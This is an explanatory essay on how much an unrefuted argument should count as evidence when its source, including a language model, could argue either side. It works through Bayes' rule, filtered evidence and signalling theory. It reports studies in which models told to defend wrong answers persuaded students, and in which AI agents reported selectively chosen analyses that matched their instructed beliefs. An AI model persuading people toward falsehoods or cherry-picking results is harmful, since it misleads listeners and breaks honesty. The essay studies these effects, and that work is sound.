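# How much an unrefuted argument should count when its source could argue either side

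## The problem and the rule for weighing evidence

An argument normally counts in favour of its conclusion, and counts for more if a careful listener has looked for errors and found none. This is less clear when whoever presents the argument could have argued for the opposite conclusion just as well. Philosophers, economists who model persuasion and, more recently, AI safety researchers have studied versions of this problem. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Here, the *source* is the person or AI system that presents the argument, and the *listener* is the person who has to decide what to believe.

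The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a well-known account of the problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a LiveJournal essay from January 2013 that he later reposted, lightly edited, on Slate Star Codex. He recalls reading pseudohistory when he was young, particularly Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which redated much of ancient Egyptian history to match the Bible. The book seemed so plainly right that Alexander could hardly be bothered to look for replies. When he did read them, he could not believe he had fallen for it. Then he read the replies to those replies and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

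Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky when he read other crackpots. Some of them wrote almost as well, all of them had what looked like overwhelming evidence, and their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. So at least some of these arguments were wrong, although every one had seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now sides with the professors of archaeology, and if somebody offers him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He calls this "the correct Bayesian action" because, if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way."

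Whether a case would have been just as convincing if its conclusion were false depends on the listener, the subject and the source. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most subjects but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he grants that ignoring arguments has drawbacks. A teenager reading Velikovsky may well find a false case as convincing as a true one, while a mathematician reading a short proof probably would not. For situations in between, the useful question is how much less convincing the case would have been if its conclusion were false.

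### Sources that can argue either side

Barristers and competitive debaters have long defended whichever side they are given. But Alexander's rounds of rebuttal existed only because people had cared enough about ancient chronology to write them, whereas a language model will write the next round on request. The newsletter post *i love to be right* gives a secondhand account of Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spending four hours refining a blog post with a model and finding the result convincing. He then asked the model to argue the opposite, and it convinced him of that instead.

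That is an anecdote, but experiments point the same way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the same models argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and average belief moved in the direction the models argued.

The cases can also be very good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved listeners 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI systems beat them by another 4.6 points. Most of that lead seems to come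 from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 in under a second. Models held to human length and pace did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Each policy had one fixed stance, so the study does not show that the same systems would have done equally well on the other side.

Having a language model write a case costs almost nothing. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* page listed the company's most capable model at $40 per million output tokens and its everyday model at $10 (a token is a word or a piece of one). A 1,000-word case takes roughly 1,400 tokens, so it would cost about six cents on the first model and a cent and a half on the second. The cheapest text model on an OpenAI price list from late November, at 50 cents per million tokens, would write it for less than a tenth of a cent. Any tokens a model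 uses for reasoning before it answers are extra, but it would take tens of thousands of them to bring the cost to a dollar.

A detailed case used to take months or years to build, so few people built one for a claim they thought false unless somebody paid them to. The existence of such a case was therefore weak evidence (very weak, as Velikovsky shows) that at least one person who had studied the matter believed the claim. Now a polished case for nearly any claim, and for its denial, either exists or could be produced within a minute for a few cents, so the existence of one no longer provides even that evidence.

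None of this shows that AI systems are changing minds on a large scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the experimental results but finds no evidence of matching effects in the real world. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their listeners five to ten months later, the effects had mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI systems. But how far people should move is a separate question from how far they do, and it comes up for anyone who has read a good argument from a chatbot and cannot fault it, even if very few such people change their vote.

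### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *prior* is the degree of belief in a claim before a piece of evidence arrives, and the *posterior* is the degree of belief afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.75 is the same as odds of 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. Odds of *a* to *b* are the same as a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

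Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and the same equation holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is often hard to estimate. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

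P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = ( P(H) / P(not-H) ) × ( P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) )

or, in words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The observation supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is not evidence either way if the ratio is 1.

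Suppose 1 person in 100 has a disease, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who do not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.09 = 10. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 sick ones test positive, and so do 891 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so about 9% of the 981 people who test positive are sick. If a patient's symptoms had already put the chance of disease at one half, the same result would give odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. The result is equally strong evidence in both cases, and the final probabilities differ only because the prior probabilities did.

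Suppose a faulty batch of the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. It still catches nine cases out of ten, which looks good on its own. But the likelihood ratio is 1, so a positive result should leave every patient's odds unchanged.

Alexander thinks his own sense of conviction works like the faulty batch when the subject is ancient history. He read Velikovsky's rivals and learned how often a *false* theory would convince him. That frequency is the bottom half of the ratio, and it is easy to forget in the middle of a good book because being convinced feels like information about the top half only.

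### What the listener has observed

Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) apply this ratio directly to arguments in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, measuring the strength of an argument A for a conclusion C by P(A | C) / P(A | not-C). They use probability because most everyday arguments are invalid in formal logic, which gives no further way to compare them, and some useless arguments are valid, such as "A, therefore B or not B", where A can be anything. Keeping track of who rebutted whom does not help much either, because a rebuttal can be worthless, as when someone denies that a book is in the library on the ground that the moon is made of cheese.

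The rule gives a sensible answer only if E is what the listener actually observed, which here is that *this source presented a case for H, and I found no flaw in it*. A listener can easily substitute either of two stronger statements, and both would make H look far better supported than it is.

One claim is "there is a sound argument for H". *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Anyone who knew that a sound argument for H existed could therefore conclude that H is true, whatever their prior. But nobody can tell that an argument is sound just by reading it, because although a reader can often check its form that way, its premises are about the world.

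Most arguments that people care about are inductive. Stanford's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* defines an inductive argument as one whose premises provide only some grounds for the conclusion. The case for a drug, a tax, or a new date for the Exodus is usually a collection of facts that support one side. Such a case can be free of errors and still mislead because of the facts its author left out.

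Persuasiveness differs from soundness because it depends on the audience as well as the argument. An old classroom trick, for example, appears to prove that 2 = 1. Let *a* = *b*, with neither equal to zero. Multiply both sides by *a* to get *a*² = *ab*. Subtract *b*² from both sides, which gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*², and factor to get (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancel (*a* − *b*). Then *a* + *b* = *b*, so 2*b* = *b*, and 2 = 1. The cancelling step divides by zero. A teacher spots the error at once, but a pupil who has not seen the trick can check every line and find nothing wrong.

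The pupil has an *unrefuted argument*, which is an argument in which a particular listener has looked for a flaw and found none, though it may still have one. The definition specifies the listener because the same text can be unrefuted for the pupil and refuted for the teacher. It also requires an attempt, because someone who only skimmed the proof has learned even less from not noticing the error. A listener who does find a flaw has not shown that H is false, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, as an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective explains.

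Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested people in a setting where no sound argument was available. Students answered 30 questions with known answers, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. In one of the experiments, the researchers took the question each student had got right with the most confidence (95% on average) and told a language model to argue for the wrong answer. After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42% of the students agreed with the model, compared with 17% when the model only stated the wrong answer. Some of the students who agreed may have deferred to the model rather than searched for a flaw and found none. Still, many more students accepted a false answer after a conversation than when the model gave no reasons.

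In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation on the ground that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. This distinction is reasonable, but it protects listeners only to the extent that they can tell good reasons from bad ones. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

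E should also not be confused with "the source believes H". A cardiologist's sincere opinion about a heart drug is evidence even without an argument, because cardiologists are right about heart drugs more often than chance. But an argument reveals such an opinion only if the source was free to argue the other way and chose not to. The models in the experiments of Jones and colleagues did not have that freedom, because they were instructed to defend one answer and would have defended the other under different instructions. The same is true of a chatbot whose user has typed "give me the best case for H". If the user asks an open question and the chatbot argues for H, its choice of side may be informative, and how informative depends on what produced the choice.

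So E has two parts: the source argued for H, and the listener looked for a refutation and found none. Each could be more likely if H is true than if H is false, or equally likely either way, and the listener has to estimate the two separately.

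## Calculating the weight of one unrefuted argument

Write A for the first part of what the listener observed, that the source argued for H, and S for the second, that the case survived the listener's attempt to refute it. The probability that both happen is the probability of A times the probability of S given A. If H is true, that makes

P(A and S | H) = P(A | H) × P(S | A, H)

and the same equation holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for the whole observation:

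P(A and S | H) / P(A and S | not-H) = ( P(A | H) / P(A | not-H) ) × ( P(S | A, H) / P(S | A, not-H) )

The first factor is the *side ratio*, which is how much likelier the source is to argue for H when H is true than when it is false. The second is the *survival ratio*, which is how much likelier a case for H is to survive this listener's scrutiny when H is true than when it is false. In words,

likelihood ratio = side ratio × survival ratio.

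The side ratio depends on how the source came to take its side. A source with an *assigned side*, a position it was told to defend whatever the truth, would have argued for H either way, so its side ratio is 1. The survival ratio depends on the listener as much as on the source. It is 1 when the listener leaves false cases unrefuted as often as true ones.

A source that could have argued the opposite just as convincingly has a survival ratio of 1, but its side ratio can still be anything. A cardiologist who could argue equally well for or against any heart drug still provides evidence by recommending one, if she recommends drugs more often when they work. The argument has no weight at all only when the side was uninformative too. (The two factors could also cancel, at 2 and 1/2 for example, but that would be a coincidence.)

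The listener has to include A because the source's reasons for speaking can change how much its words count as evidence, even when the words are true. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with the Monty Hall problem. One of three rooms holds $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the odds depend on the rule. Suppose the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not pick, choosing at random if there are two. He then opens door 2 half the time if the money is behind door 1 and every time if it is behind door 3, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of switching. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already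 picked the money, switching is certain to lose.

### Three worked cases

In each of these cases, the listener starts out thinking H is 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. The other numbers are illustrative.

(a) The listener asks a chatbot for the best case for H. The listener chose the side, so the side ratio is 1. The listener knows little about the subject and finds no flaw in 95% of the cases for true claims and 90% of the cases for false ones. The survival ratio is 0.95/0.90 = 1.06, so the likelihood ratio is also 1.06. The posterior odds are 1.06 to 4, a probability of 21%.

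(b) The same listener asks the same chatbot an open question. Suppose it argues for H 80% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if H is false. The side ratio is 4 and the likelihood ratio is 4 × 1.06 = 4.2, which raises the listener's probability for H to 51%. A one-word "yes" would have raised it to 50%, so the argument itself added about one percentage point.

(c) The side is again assigned, but the listener is an expert who leaves only 30% of false cases unrefuted. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.30 = 3.2 and the posterior is 44%. The text could be identical to the one the listener in (a) read.

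Counting claims gives the same answers. Imagine 1,000 claims like H, of which 200 are true. The last row combines the source from (b) with the expert from (c).

| Case | True claims with an unrefuted case | False claims with an unrefuted case | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Assigned side, lay listener | 190 | 720 | 1.06 | 21% |
| (b) Free choice of side, lay listener | 152 | 144 | 4.2 | 51% |
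| (c) Assigned side, expert listener | 190 | 240 | 3.2 | 44% |
| Free choice of side, expert listener | 152 | 48 | 12.7 | 76% |

In (a), 720 of the listener's 910 unrefuted arguments are for false claims, though each of the 910 may have felt like a discovery.

### What a failed case should do to belief

If an unrefuted case for H raises the listener's belief, then a case that falls apart has to lower it. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky gives the general law its name. Before looking at the evidence, the average of the beliefs a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the belief they have now:

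P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to appear virtuous. They could not have been right both times, because if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life must be evidence against it.

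The listener in (a) finds a flaw 5% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. A flaw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and lowers the listener's belief from 20% to 11%. Before the listener reads the argument, there is a 91% chance that their belief will rise by a little under one point and a 9% chance that it will fall by about nine, so the expected change is zero. For the expert in (c), the figures are 5% and 70%, so a flaw lowers their belief to below 2%. An expert who asks a capable source for its best case learns much more from finding a flaw in it than from finding none.

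In (b), the chatbot's choice of side raises the listener's probability for H to 50%. Finding a flaw in its case lowers that to 33%, which is still higher than where they started. A bad argument from a source with good judgement can therefore leave H more likely than it was before the source spoke.

The law also gives an upper limit. Both terms on the right of the equation are at least zero, so P(H | E) can be no larger than P(H)/P(E). To use this limit for an assigned side, the listener only needs to estimate, before reading, how likely they are to find no flaw. They don't need separate survival rates for true and false claims. If the estimate is 91%, a prior of 20% cannot rise above 0.20/0.91, or 22%. If they are certain they will find no flaw in whatever the chatbot writes, the limit is 20% and their probability should stay there.

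The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski explains in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) that this is easy to over-apply. People can still sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move. The listener in (a) can be 91% sure that their confidence in H will rise, but only by a little. A good case for H can also count as evidence when the source could not have argued against H, as long as it might have stayed silent or made a bad case instead. Demski also thinks that people go too far when they treat a claim as false because somebody cannot give reasons for it. People often have good grounds that they cannot put into words. If a source would often argue badly for a true claim, then a bad argument from that source is not much evidence against the claim.

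"Survived" and "failed" are coarse grades for an argument. Demski advises estimating how convincing a clever arguer's case should look, given how selectively the arguer chose the evidence, and then updating on the difference between that estimate and the actual case. A case that is weaker than expected counts against H, even if it would have looked mildly favourable coming from a neutral source.

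*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested whether people reason like this. The experiment used a game in which two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above five inches, and the other if the judge decides that it is below. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The 723 participants first predicted which stick from a sample set a contestant would show, and then played the judge.

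About two thirds of the participants had predicted that contestants would show their strongest stick. Seeing a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", or a four-inch one from the contestant arguing for "shorter", moved these participants away from that contestant's side, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other third had expected contestants to hold something back, and their average stayed at 50.1.

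The first group had the direction right. Suppose that each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine. Seeing a randomly chosen six-inch stick raises the chance that the contestant's five sticks average more than five inches from 47% to 54%. But if the six-inch stick is the contestant's longest, the chance falls below 3%. By that standard, the participants changed their judgments much less than they should have, although they may not have been sure that the contestant was showing the best stick available.

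If a chatbot is asked for its strongest case and offers two loosely relevant anecdotes, the listener has reason to think that nothing better was available, provided the chatbot really looked. A quick reply to a casual question does not support that inference.

### Is it weak evidence or none?

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* gives the usual argument for ignoring a hired advocate. One of two boxes may hold a diamond, and a clever arguer works for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with reasons. Yudkowsky says the writing is "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid."

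The blogger dkl9 disagrees in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023). Convincing arguments are hard to make, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make one. So when an arguer does make one, the claim is more likely to be true.

These positions are compatible because they concern different factors. Yudkowsky describes a side ratio of 1, since payment determined the side. dkl9 describes a survival ratio above 1, which is right whenever the listener refutes a larger share of false cases than of true ones. Most listeners probably do, at least slightly.

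The survival ratio can be no higher than 1 divided by the share of false cases that survive, because at most 100% of true cases can survive. If the listener fails to refute 90% of false cases, the ratio is at most 1.11, and an unrefuted argument can raise a prior of 20% to at most 22%. If the listener fails to refute 99%, the ratio is at most 1.01. For such a listener, "weak, not zero" is correct but makes no practical difference. dkl9's argument also depends on the arguer having only ordinary resources. Anything that makes it easier to build a convincing case for a false claim pushes the survival ratio towards 1.

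dkl9 adds that if convincing arguments for false claims are easy to make, then the wrong things convince you. That is fair, but becoming harder to convince is not in itself a cure. A listener who decides to reject half of all the cases that used to persuade them, picked without regard to quality, will accept 47.5% of true ones and 45% of false ones, and the ratio is still 1.06. They need to get better at telling true cases from false ones, and general suspicion does not help with that.

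An argument can be overwhelming evidence even if its source was assigned a side. Demski writes that after reading *The Bottom Line* he thought a listener should disregard a clever arguer's arguments altogether. He now calls this "bonkers", because it would mean ignoring a mathematical proof if the mathematician had never looked for a disproof. If a competent checker passes one false proof in a thousand and 95% of correct ones, the survival ratio is 950, and passing the check raises a prior of 20% to 99.6%. Proofs are therefore at one end of a range, though Demski had been treating them as a special exception.

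*Markets for Rhetorical Services* (2018), by the economists Barron and Powell, shows what could move an argument along that range. It models clients who buy help with persuasion from advertisers, lawyers or consultants. The client essentially always argues for the conclusion that suits them, so the audience learns nothing from which side the client takes and can judge only by the argument's strength. Each client has two limits, the strongest argument they could make if the claim is true and the strongest they could make if it is false. Barron and Powell suggest thinking of "clever" arguments as available in either case and "logical" ones as available only when the claim is true, but the audience cannot tell which kind it is hearing.

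Paid help makes arguments more informative to the audience if it mostly strengthens true cases, and less informative if it mostly strengthens false ones. In the model, arguments carry no information if the seller of the help can secretly design any kind of help and everyone knows how likely the client's claim was to be true beforehand. Barron and Powell compare this to the early American market for patent medicines. Pamphlets for a tonic called Dr. Shoop's Restorative were full of lies and at first sold plenty of it. Then customers learned that any firm could make the same claims about any product, and the advertising market essentially collapsed.

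A language model can give both kinds of help. Searching the literature for supporting studies probably helps true claims more, because they tend to have more good studies behind them. Smoothing over the weak step in a case helps false claims more, because they have more weak steps. The survival ratio for a given listener could therefore rise or fall, and we can't tell which from theory alone.

### Why a costly case used to mean something

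Signalling theory, which goes back to a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, explains why a case that took months to build was some evidence for its claim. Suppose persuading an audience is worth $10,000 to a source. The source can build a good case for $5,000 if its claim is true, but if the claim is false, finding enough evidence that seems to fit takes much longer and costs $20,000. Only sources with true claims will bother, so an audience that knows these costs can believe the claim without reading the case carefully.

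This works only if a good case costs more to make when the claim is false, and the reward lies between the two costs. If a good case cost $5,000 whether or not the claim was true, everyone would pay for one and the audience would learn nothing. When a model can write either case for a few cents, both costs are far below the reward, so any source with something to gain will argue for H whether or not it is true, and the side ratio goes to 1.

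The best evidence of a signal losing its value in this way comes from job applications. These show whether an applicant is capable, rather than whether a claim is true, but the logic is the same. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once language models had spread, tailoring no longer predicted that, and employers would pay much less for it.

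Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a writing tool that the same platform introduced in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how tailored a cover letter was and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell them from letters written with it. Similarly, an honest source who spends a month building a careful case for a true claim now gets less credit for it, because readers cannot tell it from one that took a minute.

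Employers started to rely more on workers' track records instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. It is less clear how much harm the lost signal did. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where writing conveyed nothing, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. But Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring, wages or completed jobs in the five months after the tool appeared, although they call that result preliminary.

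A signal can still work after it becomes cheaper to produce. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models applicants who can buy AI help and finds that employers can sometimes still identify the able ones, though at a cost. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, being recognised as able is worth 100, and each unit of quality in an application costs an able applicant 5 and a weaker one 10. The able applicant can stand out by spending 50 on an application of quality 10, because imitating it would cost the weaker one 100, which is all they stood to gain. If AI cuts the costs to 3 and 4, it takes a quality of 25 to discourage imitation. The able applicant then spends 75 and is worse off, even though each unit of quality costs less.

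This works only while the applicants' costs differ. If the cost were 3 for both, no amount of quality would tell them apart. Somebody who asks a model to write for or against H is in nearly the same position, since the two cases take about the same effort, and making the case longer or more polished will not help. Vaccari's applicants can instead offer evidence that AI is less able to produce for them, such as a supervised work trial. Similarly, somebody making an argument could offer something much harder to supply for a false claim than for a true one.

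### Arguments that contain no new facts

Some arguments only draw out consequences of what the listener already accepts. In standard probability theory, these should not change the listener's beliefs, because every logical truth has a probability of 1 and an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every consequence of what they believe.

People don't know everything that follows from what they already know. Few can say offhand whether 8,633 is a prime number, even though the rules of arithmetic they learned at school determine the answer. If a source says that it is 89 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication and become nearly certain that it is not prime. A listener with limited time and memory can treat the result of this check as the observation. A false factorisation would pass only if the listener made a mistake while multiplying. If that happens one time in a hundred, the survival ratio is close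 to 100. Treating the check as an observation requires the listener to assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements that are already settled in principle, which researchers call *logical uncertainty*.

But a listener who learns from logic in this way can be manipulated with correct proofs. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* concerns a reasoner that has computable probabilities, respects basic logic, and updates by Bayes' rule on each theorem it sees proved. Someone who shows this reasoner only correct proofs, but chooses which ones, can push its belief in any statement it is unsure about as low or as high as they like.

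To lower the reasoner's probability for x, the manipulator first finds a theorem t that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely if x is true. Such a theorem always exists, because otherwise a program could use the reasoner's probabilities to separate every provable statement from every refutable one, which logicians have shown no program can do. The manipulator then proves "x implies t", which is trivially correct because t is true regardless of x. The proof rules out only the case where x is true and t is false, but that case held at least half of the reasoner's belief in x. The reasoner loses that half and none of its belief in not-x, so the odds on x fall from 1:1 to at most 1:2. A second theorem of the same kind lowers them to at most 1:4, and after ten they are below 1:1,000. The manipulator can raise the odds by doing the same with not-x.

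Demski gives a real example of the first step. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem which says that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may come to doubt the axiom. The implication is real, but somebody chose to show them that one rather than a more sensible one.

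A participant in a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that the reasoner's mistake was to update on each theorem without considering who had picked it. If the reasoner expected to see evidence against x whether or not x was true, it would not need to change its belief in x unless that evidence was surprisingly strong. At the time, Demski did not know how to model this.

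Sam Eisenstat later found a partial solution, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner imagines a random process that writes an endless list of statements, each consistent with the ones before it, and takes the probability of x to be the chance that x appears somewhere on the list. When somebody proves t, the reasoner updates on "the next statement on the list is t" instead of "t is true". Until somebody proves or disproves x, it could still come next, so its probability can't fall below the chance of drawing x in a single draw. Similarly, its probability can't rise above one minus the chance of drawing not-x. The reasoner's beliefs also eventually settle on values that depend only on which statements somebody proves, not on their order.

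That limits how far a selective prover can manipulate a listener, but the limits can be very wide, because there are infinitely many statements and the chance of drawing any particular one is usually tiny. Eisenstat's imaginary process also picks statements at random, whereas a persuader picks the ones that help their case. A listener who hears a valid argument from a persuader still has to judge how easily the persuader could have found an equally valid one for the other side.

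## Counting several arguments from the same source

People who ask a chatbot to make a case usually get several arguments. A listener who finds no flaw in ten of them may mistakenly treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence and multiply their likelihood ratios. For the lay listener who asked a chatbot an open question, one unrefuted argument had a ratio of 4.2. Ten such ratios multiply to about 1.8 million, which would raise a belief of 20% to near certainty.

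Most of that is double counting. The chatbot chose its side once, so the side ratio of 4 belongs in the calculation once, however many arguments follow. Each of the other nine arguments contributes only its survival ratio, which was 1.06 for this listener. All ten survival ratios multiply to 1.7, so the combined ratio for the list is 6.9. That raises the listener's belief to 63%, compared with 51% after the first argument alone.

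Even 6.9 is probably too high. We can multiply the ratios only if the arguments are independent given whether H is true, meaning that a listener who fails to refute one is no more likely to fail to refute the next. Ten arguments from one source rarely meet this condition. Several may rest on the same study, and a gap in the listener's knowledge that hides the flaw in one may hide the flaws in others. If the listener would have failed to refute either all ten or none, the ten together count exactly as much as one. The source also chose which ten to present, which can remove most of their value even if all ten are true.

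### A truthful arguer who chooses what to report

Yudkowsky's example has two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. In *The Bottom Line*, a hired arguer makes the case for box B by pointing out that it has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds carry more often than empty ones, that box A is shiny, and that box B is lighter. She leaves out every sign that favours box A. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the law also forbids her to say anything false. Each thing she reports is then real evidence, but with enough signs to choose from, she could apparently make the listener believe whatever she liked. Her report is *filtered evidence*, meaning true information that somebody selected because it supports one conclusion.

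As in the Monty Hall problem, the listener has to take account of how the speaker chose what to say. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they had decided in advance to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they reported every head they saw, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

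We can apply the same reasoning to the boxes using numbers. Let H be the claim that box B holds the diamond, with a prior of 50%. Each sign points to box B with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the other signs. The arguer reports four signs that point to box B.

| How the four signs came to the listener | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
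|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arguer looked at four signs and reported them all | 0.130 | 0.026 | 5.1 | 84% |
| The listener asked for four, and she had ten to pick from | 0.945 | 0.618 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The listener asked for four, and she had thirty to pick from | 1.0000 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 50% |
| She had ten, could report as many as she liked, and reported four | 0.111 | 0.251 | 0.44 | 31% |

In the first row, the listener takes the four signs at face value, so the ratio is 0.6/0.4 raised to the fourth power. In the second row, the arguer can meet the request whenever at least four of her ten signs point to box B. That happens 94.5% of the time if the diamond is in box B and 61.8% if it is not. With thirty signs, she can almost always find four wherever the diamond is, so finding them is almost no evidence of its location.

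In the last row, the same four signs count against H. The arguer was free to go on and would have mentioned a fifth favourable sign if she had one, so the other six must point to box A. That leaves two more signs against H than for it, and the ratio is (0.4/0.6)² = 0.44. An arguer who reports every favourable sign from a stock of known size therefore hides nothing, because the listener can work out the rest by subtraction. If she had reported eight signs out of ten, the ratio would have been 11.4, the same as if the listener had inspected all ten.

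In a comment under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise with each point such an arguer makes, because each one rules out the possibility that she had fewer. It should drop sharply when she says "Therefore", because that rules out the possibility that she had more. With ten signs, the listener's belief goes from 50% to 51% after two points, 54% after three and 60% after four, then falls to 31% when she stops. Another commenter adds that there would be no reason for the drop if lightning struck the arguer in mid-sentence. There is also no reason for it when a chatbot stops after four reasons because the user asked for four.

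A listener who knows how many signs the arguer has to choose from can get stronger evidence by asking for more of them. An arguer with thirty signs could supply fifteen favourable ones 90% of the time if H is true and 18% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 5.1, the same as for four signs that nobody selected.

### Sources with a very large stock

A language model asked for four reasons is similar to the arguer with thirty signs. It can draw on a huge body of facts and word each one in many ways, so a listener who rejects one version may accept another.

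*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 12,681 checkable factual claims extracted from 1,500 conversations about 60 political issues. A typical conversation contained 7 claims, while the median issue had 208 across all its conversations. The 208 includes facts repeated in different conversations, and some of the claims may have been false. But even if only one in five was distinct, the chatbot had about forty claims available on a typical issue and gave any one listener only a handful of them.

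Listeners still respond to the number of claims. In the experiments with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when held to human length and pace. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners' views moved, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%.

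The stock can also consist of whole analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, which varied in details such as how they measured immigration and which countries they included, and then reported one. Half the agents had instructions saying that they believed immigration reduces support for welfare, and half had instructions saying that they believed the opposite. All were told to be rigorous, and none was told to look for a particular result. Their reports still tended to agree with the beliefs they had been given. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, a smaller gap remained between the two groups' reports, so the agents could find support for either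 view even when the data contained no real effect.

Reading the reports carefully would not have helped much. Across this question and three others, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors, and the pass rate did not differ detectably between opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 78% of those. Each run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A reader who has only the final report sees the sign from one of the hundred models, and the agent could have reported a different one.

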